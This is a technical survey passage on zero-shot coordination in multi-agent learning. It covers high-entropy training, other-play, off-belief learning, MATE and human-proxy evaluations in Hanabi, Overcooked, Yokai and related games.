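$$(x+y)' = \frac{1-\alpha}{4}\,(x+y), \qquad (x-y)' = -\frac{1+\alpha}{4}\,(x-y).$$

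The shared lean $x+y$ now grows at a rate of $(1-\alpha)/4$ instead of ¼. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the agents still settle on one action, though less firmly as $\alpha$ rises. They pick that action 98% of the time when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and 76% when it is 0.9. When $\alpha$ is above 1, the lean shrinks and both agents return to even odds.

A strong convention also cannot persist above that threshold. Learning stops only where $\alpha x = 2(2q-1)$ and $\alpha y = 2(2p-1)$. Since $|2(2q-1)| \le |y|$ and, similarly, $|2(2p-1)| \le |x|$, these conditions require $|x| \le |y|/\alpha$ and $|y| \le |x|/\alpha$. When $\alpha > 1$, both inequalities hold only if $x = y = 0$. The threshold depends on the payoffs, and would be 2 if a match earned 2 and a mismatch −2.

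### The general theorem

Forkel and colleagues proved that every Dec-POMDP has such a threshold. Above it, learning stops at exactly one policy, which training reaches from any starting point. This policy is equivariant under all the task's symmetries. Agents from separate runs therefore do as well with each other as with their own partners, and nobody needs to know the symmetries.

The proof starts from infinitely strong entropy, where the reward has no influence and learning can stop only at uniformly random play. Letting the reward have a small influence moves this resting point slightly but doesn't create another one nearby. Forkel and colleagues then show that strong entropy eventually brings every run into this neighbourhood, so there are no other resting points farther away. Equivariance follows as it did for off-belief learning, because relabelling the only resting point must give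 the same point.

The theorem assumes the policy is a table with a separate logit for every action after every possible history, and that training follows the exact gradient in continuous time. Real agents use neural networks and take discrete steps based on noisy estimates. An earlier version of the paper claimed noisy steps also converge, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim. They still conjecture that noisy steps converge when the estimates are unbiased.

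The result also depends on how entropy enters training. In the version the theorem covers, each update makes the agents' choices more random in the situations they reach, but doesn't reward them for steering towards situations where they will be able to act randomly. The maximum-entropy objective, another common approach, does reward this because it adds the entropy of the agents' choices over the whole game to the return.

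Suppose the three-action game has a second round, played only if the players earn 2 in the first, in which each player picks one of ten actions that all earn nothing. Two players who choose at random throughout have an average total entropy of about 3.2, compared with 4.6 if both always play action 1 and then choose at random among the ten. Under the maximum-entropy objective, a higher entropy coefficient therefore strengthens the incentive to settle on action 1 or action 2, and separate runs can settle on different ones.

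### Making random agents play well

Agents trained above the threshold may play poorly because so many of their choices are random. Forkel and colleagues therefore greedify the policies after training, making each agent always take its most probable action. At the resting point, an action's logit equals its expected return divided by $\alpha$, plus a constant shared by all actions. The most probable action therefore has the highest expected return, given how the agents play during training.

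In the three-action game, the calculated threshold is about 1.10, and Forkel and colleagues' trained agents stopped breaking the symmetry between 1.0 and 1.2. At the threshold, each agent plays the safe action 3 45% of the time and each of the other two actions 27% of the time, and they earn 0.70 on average. After greedification, both always play action 3 and earn 1.

The improvement is larger in the cat-and-dog game. With $\alpha$ at 8.3, when Bob sees the animal, he names it correctly 70% of the time, bails out 24% of the time and otherwise guesses wrong. Revealing the animal is still Alice's best option, but she does it in only 32% of games. The pair averages about 1.6, while the greedified pair earns 7. Forkel and colleagues found that agents trained with coefficients from 8.1 to 8.5 behaved this way. With coefficients from 7.5 to 7.9, Alice also revealed the animal, although Bob would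 still have guessed if he had seen a light signal. So the greedified agents were compatible with one another even when training had not fully removed the code.

Greedification can't help when two equivalent actions tie for best, as in the plain matching game. Small training errors then determine which action ranks higher, and separate runs may again choose differently. The earlier two-stage lever game has the same problem. After a match, choosing to repeat or switch is another matching game with payoffs of 1 and −1, so entropy above 1 suppresses both plans. Strangers average 0, although a shared plan would earn them ½.

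### Results in Hanabi

Forkel and colleagues tested the method with independent PPO, the standard algorithm behind their earlier low-entropy scores, and changed little except the entropy coefficient. They first tried coefficients from 0.01 to 0.10 in two-player Hanabi, and 0.05 gave the best cross-play. They then trained new agents with 0.05 so that luck in the first batch wouldn't inflate the final score. They also used 0.05 for three and four players, and 0.08 for five. All scores are for greedified agents.

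| Players | Low entropy (0.01): self-play | Low entropy: cross-play | High entropy: self-play | High entropy: cross-play | High entropy, second network: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 | 24.46 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 | 24.55 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 | 24.30 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 | 23.59 |

The second network processes public information, such as the stacks and the hints, separately from the cards that only some players can see. Each score comes from four training runs, or five in the five-player game.

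In two-player games, higher entropy removed almost the whole gap and lowered the self-play score by only 0.03 points. The cross-play score of 24.45 is above the 24.30 that Cui and colleagues had reached with their improved form of off-belief learning. Forkel and colleagues consider the difference statistically significant, though they calculated the standard errors with a formula that they criticise elsewhere in the paper for treating pairs that share an agent as independent. The second network scored almost the same, which makes a fluke less likely.

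High-entropy training has only a small lead over off-belief learning when both use the same modern training program. Forkel and colleagues' own off-belief agents also averaged 24.30 with two players. With three, they averaged 24.47, well above the older record of 23.02, ahead of one of the high-entropy networks and slightly behind the other. The stronger argument for high entropy is that it achieves similar results with about a sixth of the computing time and no belief network.

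The size of the gain from using a higher coefficient instead of a low one is less certain. In a separate comparison, four low-entropy agents with apparently identical settings averaged 22.78 in cross-play instead of 15.45, while the high-entropy agents again scored about 24.5. Four runs are too few to estimate the low-entropy average reliably, because a single agent with an unusual code lowers the score of every pair it joins.

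That comparison also shows that another PPO setting, $\lambda$, matters. PPO uses a separate network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how far training relies on the actual rewards that follow instead of those predictions. If the critic happens to overrate one of two equivalent actions, it can push an agent into breaking the symmetry. With the entropy coefficient at 0.05, cross-play was 7.94 when $\lambda$ was 0.5, 16.18 at 0.8 and 24.48 at 0.9. At 1, where training no longer relies on the critic's predictions of later rewards, both self-play and cross-play fell to 14.96. With an entropy coefficient of 0.01, however, a $\lambda$ of 1 gave 23.14 in cross-play.

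Agents that could see only their latest observation needed far higher coefficients to become compatible than agents with memory did. Forkel and colleagues suggest that agents without memory depend on very specialised codes, because everything they need to know has to fit into the latest move. Agents trained with different coefficients worked together almost perfectly when both values were high and fairly close, so designers don't have to choose exactly the same one.

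### Results in Overcooked

In Overcooked, Forkel and colleagues raised the coefficient to 0.50, whereas earlier studies had used values from 0.005 to 0.1. In all five standard kitchens, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed as the coefficient rose. Before greedification, both scores eventually fell because the cooks made too many random moves. After greedification, cross-play scores could keep improving up to 0.50, and in some kitchens self-play scores also kept improving.

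A smaller increase in the coefficient does less. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared self-play agents trained with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05. The higher value clearly improved cross-play in versions of Hanabi with three or four colours, but cross-play remained very low in the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit kitchens. These results are compatible with those of Forkel and colleagues because their range extended to 0.5, ten times the higher value here.

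The Overcooked gains may not come mainly from removing conventions. Gessler and colleagues found that much of the gap there arises because agents meet unfamiliar situations. An agent whose training partner often moves at random practices in many more of them. The sweeps can't separate this benefit from the one the theorem describes. Hanabi is better evidence for the theorem, because its agents clearly use clashing codes.

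### What this means for earlier comparisons

Many papers introduced a specialised method by showing that it beat self-play with a standard algorithm. If that algorithm used a low entropy coefficient, the difference may be due more to the coefficient than to the new method. Muglich and colleagues' 2025 experiment with learned relabellings is a clear example, since a higher entropy coefficient alone later gave better cross-play in two-player Hanabi than their method did.

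The first other-play experiments used Q-learning, which has no entropy bonus of this kind, so Forkel and colleagues' results don't show that a simple change of setting would have kept those agents from learning arbitrary conventions. But other evidence also suggests that the failure of self-play depends on design choices. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) describes R3D2, an agent that trained only by self-play and still worked well with copies trained from other seeds. The paper attributes this to how the agent represents the game.

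Newer comparisons still leave out the high-entropy baseline. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) train agents with partners that have learned to avoid certain states and therefore solve the task in different ways. In one test, four agents on a small grid must reach four different destinations. Independent PPO scored 990 in self-play and 77 in cross-play, while the new method scored 982 and 957. The baselines didn't include a high-entropy version of independent PPO, so it's unclear how much of the improvement needed the new method.

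High entropy wouldn't necessarily have closed that gap, since it fails in the card game Yokai and in the card-matching task of *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*. But it is easy to try, and Forkel and colleagues recommend testing a much wider range of entropy coefficients than usual and measuring cross-play for each, because anyone choosing by self-play scores alone would have picked 0.01 in Hanabi. Wolski and colleagues say that their reassuring result about different implementations of other-play may not carry over to off-belief learning, which they didn't test.

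### When entropy rules out the best policy

The theorem guarantees that agents will be compatible, but not that they will play well. Forkel and colleagues show this by raising the penalty for revealing the animal from 3 to 8. Revealing then earns 2, which is still the best that strangers can do, since bailing out earns 1.

The threshold doesn't change with the price. Suppose Alice starts to favour "on" for cats and "off" for dogs, with a difference of $u$ between the logits, and Bob starts to favour "cat" after "on" and "dog" after "off", with a difference of $v$. Alice's lean makes the guess that fits her code worth $10u$ more to Bob than the other guess. His lean makes the signal that fits the code worth $20gv$ more to Alice than the other signal, where $g$ is the probability with which an unbiased Bob names each animal after a light signal. Entropy pulls the two leans back in proportion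 to $\alpha$, so they reinforce each other only if

$$200\,g > \alpha^2, \qquad g = \frac{1}{2+e^{1/\alpha}}.$$

This puts the threshold at about 8.0, which agrees with the change that Forkel and colleagues saw between 7.9 and 8.1.

When revealing the animal reduces the pair's reward by 8, it beats bailing out only if Bob earns more than 9 on average after seeing the animal. With $\alpha$ at 8.3, his random mistakes keep his average at 6.6, so Alice prefers to bail out. After greedification she always does, so the pair earns 1. Bob becomes reliable enough only when $\alpha$ is below about 4.0, but the light codes form again at those values, so no single value of $\alpha$ both prevents the codes and leaves revealing worthwhile.

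Off-belief learning avoids this problem. It makes Bob ignore the light without making him prone to mistakes, so at a low temperature he still names the animal he sees and Alice still reveals it for 2.

Both methods fail in another of Forkel and colleagues' examples, a game in which two players earn 3 if both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, 2 if both choose action 3, and nothing otherwise. High entropy favors the first two actions because each earns more than action 3 with a partner who chooses almost at random. Off-belief learning with a random reference policy favors them for the same reason. Under either method, the players pick between the two actions by chance and average 1.5. Other-play finds action 3 and earns 2, but only if it is given the symmetry between the first two actions.

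## Where do these remedies fail among AI agents?

Other-play solves the last of these games because action 3 stands out from the other two. In some tasks no option stands out, so agents that treat equivalent options alike can only guess unless they can agree on one during play. The remedies have also fallen short on newer benchmarks, partly because of how agents observe the game and which situations they have trained on.

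### When no option stands out

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* introduced the Card Alignment Game in October 2026. Two players see five coloured cards and earn 1 if they pick the same one. Before choosing, each can point to cards for seven steps, but neither sees where the other points. Self-play agents settle on a rule such as "pick green". Other-play shuffles the colours and positions separately for each agent, so no such rule works.

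An agent trained this way faces a partner who is equally likely to pick any of the five cards. If the agent picks card $c$ with probability $p_c$, the chance of a match is

$$\sum_{c=1}^{5} p_c \cdot \tfrac15 = \tfrac15.$$

So 0.2 is the best possible score for agents that treat the cards alike and cannot see each other's behaviour. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play*, which used 48 seeds per method, other-play agents scored at this level in both self-play and cross-play. Agents trained with ordinary independent PPO (IPPO) solved the game with their own partners but scored only at chance with others.

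High-entropy training didn't help either. Cross-play never rose above chance, even with entropy coefficients as high as 100,000. All five cards tie for best, and greedification can't help with ties.

The paper's own method, MATE, gives the agents a signal they can use during the game. Each agent's network produces an attention map, which shows how much weight it puts on each part of the image. At every step, agent $i$ receives the map that its partner $j$ produced one step earlier. Because other-play has shuffled the two agents' views differently, the program first translates the map into agent $i$'s view:

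$$\tilde{A}^j_{t-1} = \phi^i\big((\phi^j)^{-1}(A^j_{t-1})\big).$$

MATE also trains each agent to look at the objects its partner will focus on. An object detector marks the area that each card covers, and the program adds up agent $i$'s attention over each area to get a distribution $p^i_t$ over the cards. The target distribution $q^j_t$ gives a card the weight $\eta^{\delta}$ if the partner will next focus on it in $\delta$ steps, and then scales the weights to sum to 1. In this game $\eta$ is 0.9, so if the partner focuses on green now and blue two steps later, the weights are 1 and 0.81 and the target is 55% green and 45% blue. The extra loss is the cross-entropy between the target and the agent's own attention,

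$$H\big(q^j_t,\, p^i_t\big) = -\sum_{e} q^j_t(e)\,\ln p^i_t(e),$$

where $e$ runs over the objects, averaged over both agents and every step of the episode. Training adds a multiple of this average to the usual IPPO loss.

MATE agents scored 0.872 in self-play and 0.823 in cross-play. Their attention gradually settled on the same card, which both then picked. Removing any one of the method's three parts (other-play, the partner's map or the extra loss) reduced cross-play scores to chance. Without other-play, the agents still scored perfectly with their own partners, so they could coordinate on arbitrary choices even when the attention signal was available.

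The comparison favours MATE because its agents have a channel that the other agents lack. Suppose other-play agents could see where their partner points. They could first point at random and stay on any card on which they match. After a mismatch, each could toss a coin between the two cards they had pointed to. They would still disagree after the final choice only if the first step and all seven coin tosses failed, which has a probability of

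$$\tfrac45\left(\tfrac12\right)^7 \approx 0.6\%.$$

This rule treats all the cards alike, so it's compatible with other-play. The experiment therefore shows that attention can supply a missing channel, but not that it works better than visible pointing would. Agents that received the attention map without the extra loss did no better than chance, so the channel wasn't enough by itself. Designers would also have to agree on a format for sharing attention maps and would need an object detector during training.

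MATE also did best in Level-Based Foraging, where two agents on a 12-by-12 grid have 50 steps to collect eight apples and must pick up each one together. It scored 0.460 in self-play and 0.446 in cross-play, compared with 0.356 and 0.229 for IPPO. Other-play narrowed IPPO's gap between the two scores but lowered its self-play score, while high entropy raised both scores without fully closing the gap. MATE agents did better with agents they hadn't trained with than IPPO agents did with their own training partners, so part of MATE's gain probably comes from learning the task better.

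### Conventions that agents must form during play

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 so that cooks would need information from each other. Both cooks see the whole kitchen in the original game, but in the new experiments each sees only two cells in every direction and starts in a random place. The recipe can change after each delivery, and serving the wrong dish loses 20 points.

In the "test-time" kitchens, only one cook can see the recipe and no button reveals it to the other, but the cooks receive a signal after each correct delivery. Two strangers could therefore build a code by trial and error, for example by remembering which ingredient on the counter came before a correct dish. An agent that learns one fixed code in training cannot do this.

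The table gives average cross-play scores for ten seeds per method. The "grounded" kitchens have the button, which reveals the recipe but incurs a penalty. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and their earlier versions.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Extra starting states | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
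| Grounded, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-time, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-time, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

In the test-time kitchens, self-play agents scored 145 and 194 with their own partners, but agents paired with strangers lost nearly all of that under every method. Other-play raised strangers' scores to nearly zero. A team that never served a dish would also score zero, so the improvement may just mean that the agents served fewer wrong dishes.

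Off-belief learning would probably fail here too, although Gessler and colleagues didn't test it. Hayler and colleagues point out that an agent that treats its partner's past actions as random would ignore any convention the two had just formed.

Hayler and colleagues found a similar problem with language models. They gave the models the same instruction, to avoid any signalling convention or division of roles that could be swapped for an equivalent one. In a version of the cat-and-dog game, the models then consistently chose to reveal the animal. Across nine small games, the instruction reduced Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate in six and GPT-5.2's in five. But in games where partners had time to establish a convention, the models kept taking the safe option instead. The researchers consider this excessive caution better than relying on arbitrary codes, because it avoids the worst failures.

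The instruction helped less with models that wrote a complete program before play began, narrowing their SP-XP gap in only two of the games. Their programs changed in response to the instruction but rarely handled unusual cases.

### Unfamiliar states or incompatible conventions?

*ConventionPlay* (2026) calls two policies compatible if they earn a high return together and incompatible if they earn a low one. The return is easy to measure, but a low return doesn't show why a pair fails. The agents may have learned different conventions, or one may never have practised the situations that the other creates.

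One way to separate these causes is to ask whether any single policy could have succeeded with all the partners. Suppose $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_m$ are joint policies from separate runs, and a newcomer with policy $\sigma$ takes the second seat. If some $\sigma$ satisfies

$$J(\pi_k^1, \sigma) \approx J(\pi_k^1, \pi_k^2) \quad \text{for every } k,$$

then the partners' conventions don't make failure unavoidable. In Gessler and colleagues' earlier button game, Bob has such a policy, because checking whether the bulb's number is odd or even works with every Alice. In the cat-and-dog game he doesn't, because no fixed way of reading the light suits two Alices who use opposite codes.

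An adaptive agent may be able to fit in with several conventions by watching its partners. The four-destination task used by Kang and colleagues has $4! = 24$ ways to assign agents to goals, but every agent can see where the others are going. This helps explain how Kang and colleagues' state-avoiding training partners raised cross-play so much without making all agents adopt the same assignment. Fictitious co-play, whose partners differ less clearly in their routes, reached only 236 in cross-play.

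In the original Overcooked, the cooks have no private information to signal, and most kitchens have few good strategies, so unfamiliar states plausibly caused much of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores. Gessler and colleagues reached that conclusion after extra starting states raised cross-play scores. Their results for OvercookedV2 suggest that unfamiliar states are still a problem in one of the new kitchens.

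In the Demo Cook kitchens, one cook sees the recipe and the other has to infer it from what the first cook carries and puts in the pot. The cooks don't need to agree on what these actions mean, because an ingredient in the pot becomes part of the dish. In the simple version, extra starting states raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112, while other-play raised it only to 47. Much of the shortfall in cross-play therefore seems to come from a lack of practice. In the grounded ring kitchen and both test-time kitchens, cross-play scores stayed below zero even with extra starting states, which is stronger evidence that the cooks use clashing codes.

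### How the format of observations matters

The format of agents' observations can also make a large difference. Gessler and colleagues placed each cook's limited view inside a blank map of the whole kitchen, so a given counter always appeared in the same place in the input, wherever the cook stood. The MATE experiments instead put the agent at the centre of the image and cropped everything outside its view.

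In the simple Demo Cook kitchen, other-play's cross-play score rose from 47 with the original map format to 116.8 with the centred one. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play* attributes the gain to the change of format. With the original maps, agents developed extra conventions tied to fixed positions, and other-play did not remove them because it swapped only the two recipe ingredients.

However, agents trained without other-play improved about as much. IPPO, which doesn't use other-play, scored 104.2 in cross-play with the centred format, compared with 36 for self-play in the original study. Other-play scored 12.6 points higher than IPPO, but this difference is smaller than the combined standard error of about 21. Most of other-play's apparent success in this kitchen therefore came from the new set-up, which changed the network as well as the format.

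Conventions about positions are one possible explanation. Another is that a network with a centred view can use what it has learned at one counter when it stands at another, so it meets fewer unfamiliar situations. The original study's score of 112 with extra starting states is close to both of the new scores, which fits this second explanation. Testing both formats with and without extra starting states could distinguish between the two.

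MATE scored highest in the same kitchen, with 132.2 in cross-play, but the best high-entropy agents scored 125.3, and the standard errors are too large to show a real difference. Attention could also provide only a limited benefit, because the cooks' views overlapped on only 262 of 400 time steps.

For language models, the wording of a task plays a similar role. Hayler and colleagues found that GPT models chose to reveal the animal more often when "light on" and "light off" became "red light" and "blue light", although the payoffs stayed the same. Models that wrote programs often paired the animals with the signals in alphabetical order. But some put "on" before "off", while others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which gave the opposite code. Translation can cause the same mismatch, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

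### Keeping track of beliefs in Yokai

*The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) provides a harder test by adapting a cooperative card game in which players group face-down cards by colour. The main experiments use two players and nine cards in three colours. Every card must touch another along a side, and the team wins if the cards of each colour form one connected group.

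On each turn, a player looks privately at two cards, moves one card, and then either turns over a hint card or places one on a face-down card. A hint card shows one or more colours, but players can place it on a card of any colour, so it may be misleading. Once a card has a hint on it, players can no longer move it or look at it.

A player may also end the game at the start of a turn. If the cards are correctly grouped at the end of the game, the score is

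$$S = 5N_{\text{face-down}} + 2N_{\text{unplaced}} + N_{\text{correct}} - N_{\text{wrong}},$$

where the first two terms count hint cards still face down and those turned over but not placed, and the last two count correct and wrong hints. With two players, winning without using any of the four hint cards would earn 20, while using them all correctly would earn only 4. Good players therefore stop early, which means judging when the cards are sorted without having seen them all. Part of the evidence is the partner's behaviour: if she looks at two cards and then moves one next to a card that both players know is blue, the card she moved is probably blue too.

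Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained 12 seeds per method and gave the agents a memory aid that kept showing them the colour of every card they had looked at.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play games that ended early in a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 | 18% |
| High entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 | 50% |
| Other-play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 63% |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 43% |
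| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 53% |

When agents were paired with strangers, all the remedies scored higher than self-play, but none did well. Even other-play scored only slightly more than the 4 points that a cautious team would earn by using every hint correctly. Five people who played 25 games without the memory aid averaged 5.7. Without it, other-play agents scored 0.0, and a network with a better memory raised this only to 0.3.

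Off-belief learning suffers because hints in Yokai can be false. In Hanabi, even a hint from a random player rules out some cards, because the rules require hints to be true. A random Yokai player would be equally likely to put a blue hint on a card of any colour, so the hint tells a level 1 agent nothing:

$$P(\text{blue} \mid \text{blue hint}) = P(\text{blue}) = \tfrac13.$$

A random player's moves don't reveal colours either, so at level 1 each agent learns almost only from the two cards it looks at each turn. Higher levels can infer more from a partner's actions, but their belief network has to learn from unreliable signals. Training is also slower, because each imaginary game must run for eight steps, compared with two in two-player Hanabi.

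Other-play needs the right symmetries. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues shuffled only the colours, as in Hanabi, the cross-play score was 2.1. Rotating the grid raised it to 4.8, with or without colour shuffling. Agents can keep a habit such as building the first group in the top left corner when the colours change, but rotation disrupts it. Other-play's cross-play score also depended on the entropy coefficient. It was 1.1 at a coefficient of 0.01, 4.8 at 0.05 and 0.0 at 0.08.

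Forkel and colleagues found that in Yokai, raising the entropy coefficient alone closed the gap between self-play and cross-play scores only once the agents could no longer learn the game properly. Greedification, which restored good play in Hanabi and Overcooked, didn't do so in Yokai.

In the three-player game, the high-entropy agents ended every game on the first move and scored 0.9 in both self-play and cross-play. This is what pure luck would earn. If the nine cards start in a three-by-three square, they are already sorted in 60 of the 1,680 possible colour arrangements. An immediate win is worth 25 points with three players, and

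$$25 \times \frac{60}{1680} \approx 0.9.$$

These agents scored the same in self-play and cross-play, but they had not learned to play. With three players, other-play agents averaged 1.2 in cross-play, barely more than they would have scored if the game had ended immediately.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues also tested how well a linear model could predict the cards' colours from the agents' memory. The model was less accurate in cross-play, which they interpret as a failure to maintain consistent beliefs with new partners. But they had trained the model only on self-play games, so the agents' memory may still have encoded the colours, but differently in unfamiliar situations. As in Overcooked, training with extra starting states would help show how much of the gap comes from lack of practice.

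### Does success in Hanabi predict success elsewhere?

The best methods now score so close to Hanabi's maximum of 25 that it is hard to rank them by score. Ruhdorfer and colleagues also report that the methods rank differently in Yokai. High entropy came first in Hanabi, followed by off-belief learning and then other-play, but in Yokai other-play came first and off-belief learning last.

Only part of this reversal is secure. Other-play's 2-point lead over the best level of off-belief learning is several times the standard error, but its 0.7-point lead over high entropy is smaller than the standard error of the high-entropy score alone, which is 0.8. Other-play's score seems reliable, since Wolski and colleagues found almost the same average across different implementations.

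Hanabi results are still useful for choosing which methods to try. Other-play, off-belief learning and high entropy all raised cross-play in Hanabi and again in two-player Yokai. High entropy also helped in Overcooked and foraging. The advice to test a wide range of entropy coefficients and measure cross-play for each also applies to Yokai, where other-play works only within a narrow range of those coefficients.

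Hayler and colleagues found that language models that invented arbitrary codes in the cat-and-dog game made similar mistakes in a small version of Hanabi. In one common failure, the player who received a hint assumed that every hinted card would eventually be playable, but the player who gave the hint was not following that rule.

Results in Hanabi don't predict how much a method will help in a task with a different structure. In Hanabi, hints are always true, the main symmetry is obvious, and players never have to decide when to stop. Off-belief learning benefits from the true hints, and other-play benefits from the obvious symmetry, so gains are likely to be smaller in tasks that lack these features. Gessler and colleagues warn against replacing Hanabi with any other single benchmark, including their own.

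## Do the remedies help with people and with partners trained in other ways?

Almost every test so far has paired agents trained by the same method, and other-play depends on having such a partner. An other-play agent learns to avoid arbitrary conventions on the assumption that its partner will avoid them too. Hu and colleagues designed the method for partners that are also built to work with strangers. People, however, bring names for things, habits from earlier games and a sense of which option stands out.

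A change to the lever game shows how this can lower an agent's reward. Suppose one of the nine levers worth 1 is red, and a person pulls it 60% of the time and the 0.9 lever 20% of the time. An other-play agent always pulls the 0.9 lever, so it earns $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ on average. Pulling the red lever would earn 0.6, but the agent's training treats that lever as interchangeable with the other eight. *ConventionPlay* argues on similar grounds that other-play is unrealistic for working with people, who often follow habits from earlier interactions even when a solution that doesn't rely on arbitrary labels exists.

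### How much people read into a hint

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) estimates how far people go beyond the literal content of hints in Hanabi. It uses the measure that Fukushima and Puphal applied to off-belief agents, which is the failure rate expected on a literal reading minus the actual rate. The difference was 26.2 percentage points in games between people on the website hanab.live and −0.6 in simulated games between simple rule-based programs. People also often passed over the card that looked safest on a literal reading. That card would have failed 15.6% of the time, while the card they played failed 5.3% of the time.

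The same analysis covers an older experiment in which 228 people played 2,040 games, each with one of three programs assigned at random. Two of the programs chose hints by reasoning about what they wanted the person to do, and the third just gave informative hints. If the hints are read literally, the cards that people played had a 38% to 41% chance of failure with all three programs. But people failed 34.4% of the time with the third program and as little as 14.4% with the others.

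People therefore seem to take similar risks whether or not their partner's hints carry an intended message. Two participants made more than half of the plays, but the contrast also appeared when Fukushima and colleagues compared the same person's games with different programs. A partner that avoids conventions can still mislead someone who expects its hints to have more than their literal meaning.

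### Twenty people and two bots

Hu and colleagues tested other-play with people in 2020. They recruited 20 members of a board-game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot, without any information about either. Two people played each deck, one with each bot, so an unlucky deal affected both bots.

People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. They ran out of lives in 45% of games with the first and 85% with the second. The other-play bot had the higher score on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and lost on three. If the bots had been equally good, each of the 18 decks without a tie would have been a coin toss, and the chance of at least 15 wins would have been

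$$\frac{816+153+18+1}{2^{18}} \approx 0.4\%.$$

So the other-play bot was very probably the better partner for these players, but it is less clear that other-play was the reason, because the bots also differed in other ways. The other-play bot had also been trained to predict cards, an auxiliary task that had raised scores with AI partners even more than other-play had. It also came from a newer training set-up, where it was the best of 12 agents in cross-play, while the self-play bot came from an earlier release. Hu and colleagues didn't pair people with a bot that had the auxiliary task and the newer set-up but no other-play.

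The scores also depend on teams keeping their points after losing all their lives. Under the published rules, nine of the other-play games and 17 of the self-play games would have scored 0. Even with perfect scores in every other game, the other-play bot could have averaged at most 13.75 and the self-play bot 3.75. The other-play bot would still have looked much better than the self-play bot, but less like a competent partner. Hu and colleagues mention that an earlier hand-written program averaged about 15 points with people, roughly the same as their bot.

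The self-play bot's result also suggests that cross-play may not be a reliable substitute for tests with people. The bot had done well with agents that differed from it only in random seed, but it did badly with the board-game players.

A good score doesn't guarantee that people like their partner, either. Fukushima and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Siu and colleagues in which people preferred a rule-based Hanabi agent to a learned one trained with other-play, although the scores were similar. In their Overcooked tests, Kang and colleagues measure the score, but also count how often the players block each other per delivery and ask people to rate on a seven-point scale how fluently the team worked.

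### Partners built from human games

Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) replaced the people with human proxies, which are programs that imitate them. They built the proxies from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live. The players in these games follow the H-group conventions, a published collection of strategies, and combine them in different ways.

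First, a neural network learned from human games to predict each player's next move. This method is called behavioural cloning. Clones tend to play poorly in positions that didn't occur in those games. When three-player clones played with copies of themselves, they lost all their lives in about 71% of games.

The second step improved the clones through self-play while penalising them for moving away from human habits. Training minimised

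$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{self-play}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{proxy}}\big),$$

where $L_{\text{self-play}}$ is the usual loss for independent PPO and the second term measures how far the proxy's action probabilities differ from the clone's. With $\lambda$ at 0, this would be ordinary self-play, and the agents could drift into conventions of their own. The finished three-player proxies lost all their lives in only about 0.3% of games.

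The proxies still resembled people in several ways. In two-player games they hadn't trained on, their most likely move matched the human player's 63% of the time, which was 3 to 8 percentage points below the clones' rate. They also gave hints roughly as often as people did and had about as much information on the cards they played. But Dizdarević and colleagues left games between people and the proxies for future work. The proxies also represent players who know a shared convention system, so they may be poor stand-ins for members of an ordinary board-game club.

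Developers register an entry and play 1,000 games online with the proxies, which they can't download. This makes it harder to tune an agent to these particular partners. The challenge also provides 3,079 human games for training. A team that loses all its lives scores 0.

| Training method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | Not tested |
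| Best response to a clone | Public games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved by regularised self-play | Public games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Clone alone | Public games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to a clone | Full collection | 22.59 | 18.80 |

A best response is an agent trained to play well with a given partner, here a clone. Carroll and colleagues introduced this approach in Overcooked in 2019.

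Off-belief learning did best among the entries that followed the challenge's limit on data, although it used no human games. In the 2021 experiments, level 4 agents had averaged 23.76 with one another, so their score fell by less than 3 points with the proxies. Agents at higher levels infer more from a partner's actions, which may help with partners who expect hints to carry extra meaning. But Fukushima and Puphal found that depth of reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference between people and these agents.

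Other-play helped much less. Its two-player mean was 13.91, which was 3.75 points above ordinary self-play. Its median was 19, so the better half of its games averaged at least 19 and the worse half at most 8.8. Many of the worse games probably ended with no lives left. So other-play agents often worked well with the proxies, but some of their habits still caused serious misunderstandings.

Human data helped a lot when there was enough of it. With the full collection, the best-response agents scored 22.59, close to the proxies' own 22.76. That comparison favours the best-response agents, because the proxies came from the same collection. With the small public set, the same approach scored below off-belief learning in two-player games and dropped to 11.89 with three players.

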